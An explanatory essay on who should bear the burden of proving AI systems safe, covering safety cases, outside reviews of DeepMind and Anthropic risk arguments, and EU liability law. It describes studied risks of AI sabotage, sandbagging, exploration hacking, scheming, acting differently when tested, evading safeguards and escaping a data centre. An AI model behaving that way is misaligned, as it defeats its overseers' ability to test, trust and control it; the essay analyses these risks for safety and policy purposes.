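Wasil, Clymer and colleagues proposed in *Affirmative Safety* (2024) that companies working on high-risk AI should have to show that they keep the risks below acceptable levels. A regulator could then stop a system's release without having to prove that the system is dangerous.

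The models of evidence from economics mostly support requiring developers to prove safety. The developer has the system, the training records and the logs of how its employees use it, and outsiders can see these only with its permission. It also chooses which tests to run. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model investigates only as carefully as the judge requires, and a developer that wants to release a product has a similar incentive. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it keeps the profits while other people bear much of the risk.

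The main objection is that nobody can yet meet the burden, so imposing it would amount to a ban. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as needlessly withholding a safe system. On the decision-theoretic view, the developer should release the system only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,001. If the developer expects people to use the system a million times, and any use could cause the catastrophe, the chance per use can be at most about one in a billion. To be 95 percent confident of that from testing alone, the developer would need about three billion realistic tests without a failure.

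A ban would harm people too, such as patients who would have benefited from a medical discovery. It might also shift the market to a developer in a country with weaker rules.

Supporters can reply that the law never requires certainty, and that a regulator can set the standard lower or approve only a limited use. Either change may also produce better evidence. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model of costly investigations, a prosecutor who cannot afford to meet the threshold doesn't investigate at all. Similarly, a developer facing an impossible standard would have little reason to study its system's safety.

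But the reply leaves out the extra risk that a lower standard would allow. If the best available evidence can lower the estimated probability of catastrophe only to 1 in 100, and the harms justify a limit of 1 in 1,001, a standard that developers could meet would allow a risk about ten times too large. As with psychiatric commitment in *Addington*, the argument for a lower standard is strongest where somebody can still correct a mistake, in this case by withdrawing the system.

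### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and military equipment. A typical one starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. If an engineer argues that a bridge is strong enough because samples of its steel passed a test, one defeater would be that the samples came from a different supplier. The engineer then has to answer the doubt with more evidence, or say how much risk remains and why it is acceptable.

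In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched how a developer might one day argue that an AI doing research inside the company, and somewhat more capable than its staff, would not commit serious sabotage, such as producing false research results. In their plan, one copy of the AI advises staff but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, it returns something like a research paper and the developer resets the data centre. The developer trains the AI through debate and keeps training it during use.

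The argument has four main claims, each with its own possible defeaters.

| Claim | A possible defeater |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | A debater avoided trying some winning strategies, so training never reinforced them |
| Debaters using those strategies make mistakes in only a small share of cases | Human judges reward wrong answers, or nobody can find the flaw in a false argument |
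| The error rate stays low while the AI is in use | New kinds of questions make the AI less honest faster than training corrects it |
| The company can tolerate that many errors | A single mistake lets the AI out of the data centre |

Buhl and colleagues call the first of these defeaters exploration hacking. To test for it, a developer could hold one debater fixed and train its opponent to beat it. If the fixed debater keeps winning about as many rewards as before, it was probably already using its best strategies. But the opponent might be holding back as well. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee, and they expect to need new ways of examining what happens inside a model.

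For the fourth claim, they multiply the most that one bad decision could cost by the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining. If a bad decision costs at most $2,000 and retraining happens every 500 decisions, the company risks at most $1 million before each retraining. With a perfect training signal, the total loss grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of decisions. Making 100 times as many decisions raises the limit on the total loss only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls by 90%. This reasoning fails if one decision could do unlimited damage, so they chose a restricted use.

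Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind today. As in the breach of contract case, every claim in the argument has to be true. If there are four independent claims and each is 95 percent likely, the chance that all four are true is only 81 percent. To reach 99 percent, each claim would have to be about 99.75 percent likely.

They suggest combining the argument with others, such as tests in which the AI has an apparent chance to misbehave unseen. If two independent arguments each have a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 4 percent. But the arguments may share an assumption, for instance that the AI behaves the same way whether or not it notices that it is being tested. If that assumption is wrong, both arguments can fail together, so the chance that both fail is higher than 4 percent.

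### An outside review of DeepMind's case

People who write a safety case for their own product may start out convinced that it is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

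To counter this bias, a team of six outsiders spent about four person-months trying to show that one of Google DeepMind's published safety cases failed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes their work. DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, an AI could cause such harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also had situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances. Lacking either ability would be enough to make it safe, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked both.

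Barrett and colleagues first had trouble working out what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they chose their own definition, which included any incident causing losses above $1 billion. DeepMind had said that the case covered "internal deployment", but not whether this meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Company-wide use would give the AI access to products such as Android and Search.

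They then attacked the premise that an AI under ordinary supervision would need exceptional stealth. In two cases, ordinary controls let one bad change through without anyone having to hide it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

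Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion limit, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample. It suggests that a saboteur might need only to make the damage look like an honest mistake, which takes less stealth than the most skilled humans have. Because the outage was an accident, it doesn't show that a saboteur could do the same without any deception.

The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results were if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims, such as that Gemini did not reliably match the stealth of top human performers on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that mattered, that Gemini lacked this ability in real use. They declined to put numbers on these ratings because the tests overlapped and the estimates would be too subjective.

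DeepMind had not shown that Gemini wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The reviewers added that a safety case based on a model's lack of certain abilities needs to state what observations would make it invalid, because developers normally try to improve several of those abilities.

The verdict was harsh partly because the reviewers used a demanding standard. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires ruling out every credible doubt that could change the conclusion, which is close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They applied it because a mistake could do severe harm, but it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They also praised the case as clearer than most public arguments for releasing an AI. DeepMind's evidence might justify further research with the model, but on the reviewers' account it was too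 weak to justify giving the model access to important systems.

### When a reviewer agrees but finds the proof inadequate

The AI developer Anthropic also publishes arguments about the risks from its models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. By August 2026, the argument had grown to eight numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including that the models probably could not do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment.

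Several layers of protection can make a risk very small. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model can act covertly, a 5 percent chance that it is badly misaligned and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 percent. But a model that can act covertly may also be better at hiding misalignment and avoiding safeguards. If the chance of misalignment is 20 percent for such a model and the chance that the safeguards fail is 50 percent, the chance of all three is 1 percent, ten times as high.

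Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

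These findings are consistent. The evidence met a standard that requires one conclusion to be more probable than the other, but not a standard that requires confidence that the alternative is false. A civil court might find for Anthropic and a criminal court against it on the same evidence.

The difference matters because an unlikely possibility can account for most of the danger. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 in 1,000. The reviewer's best guess is 1 in 1,000, but the average is about 6 in 1,000, and most of that comes from the higher figure, which the evidence could not rule out. Someone deciding whether to release the model should use the average.

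METR had made a related criticism in May. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

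Opus 4.6 would have passed a rule that required it to be safe, but failed one that required Anthropic to have proved it was safe. Courts decide on the evidence in front of them, and the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A developer can't count on reassuring evidence turning up later, so there is reason to require proof at release, even though this looks pedantic when the model turns out to be harmless.

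METR later received much more access to the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models of mid-July. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public cannot fully check its reasoning.

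A suspicious judge would normally assume that hidden evidence is unfavorable to whoever hides it, as in the example of the factories and the river. Here the developer has a plausible innocent reason to hide evidence, so doing so should count less against it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers say what they are withholding, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. The reviewers can then act as fact-finders, but everyone else has to trust them.

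### Capabilities that tests cannot rule out

As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that a system is safe because its abilities are limited. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought it was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on the trend from earlier models, some poor choices the model made in an open-ended research task, and limited information from Anthropic.

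Companies have sometimes responded to this kind of uncertainty by treating an AI system as if it had a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use in making weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that it did. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution against the use of ChatGPT agent in making biological weapons.

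This works like a presumption of danger with a mild penalty, because the developer may still release the model if it adds safeguards. A false alarm mostly means extra expense and some refusals of harmless questions from scientists. Helping someone make a biological weapon would be far worse, so on Kaplan's reasoning even a small probability of danger is enough to require the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework contains a presumption in the other direction. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either. This is reasonable if the gap between the two levels is wide and progress between tests is slow. If a new training method suddenly improves the models, the presumption may become false before the next round of tests.

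It is less clear what a company should do when it can't show that its safeguards are good enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange about this between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy had abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argued that a company does more to raise the industry's standards if its models are among the best.

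Amodei's argument has some force, since a developer that stops alone may lose its influence while its competitors carry on. But a burden of persuasion needs a consequence for the side that fails to meet it. Without a commitment to stop, a risk report can inform the public and embarrass the company, but Anthropic can go ahead even if the report is unconvincing. Anthropic is also both the claimant and the fact-finder, because it makes the case for release and then decides whether to accept it. Only an outside body with the power to refuse release could change that, just as the FDA can refuse to approve a drug.

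### What European law requires

The European Union has given AI companies parts of the burden of proof, mostly without requiring official approval before release. Its revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Somebody who sues over an injury still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume that the product was defective if:

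- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it, which the court can do once the claim is plausible;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

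If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant has to show only that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as an example of such complexity, as well as cases in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose. She can't explain why the software set that dose, but she may be able to show that a fault is likely. The company, which has the software and its records, would then have to show that something else caused the overdose, such as a nurse entering the wrong weight. In countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of conviction in civil cases, this could be a large change.

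A company can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. For AI this defence could have a perverse effect, because poor understanding of how models work makes it hard for a developer to prove that its system is safe but might also help the developer in court after somebody gets hurt.

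The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, imposes duties before any injury happens. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have to identify and reduce the risks, test the system, document the results and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also demonstrate compliance if an authority asks. Providers therefore have to produce evidence, but for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, they assess their own compliance and can sell the system without first convincing an outside fact-finder.

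The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, is capable enough to pose systemic risks if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Systemic risks are those that could spread widely through society. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can reject the argument if the developer doesn't substantiate it. Developers of models in this group have to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable and explain their reasoning in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

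In 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for lawsuits that require proof of a company's fault. A claimant would have had to prove that the company broke a duty of care and that the AI's output caused the damage. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court could have presumed a causal link between them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

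The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. If a bank's AI wrongly refuses someone a loan and her business fails, she has to rely on national rules of evidence. Unless those rules help her, she will have to prove what went wrong inside a system that only the bank and its supplier can examine.
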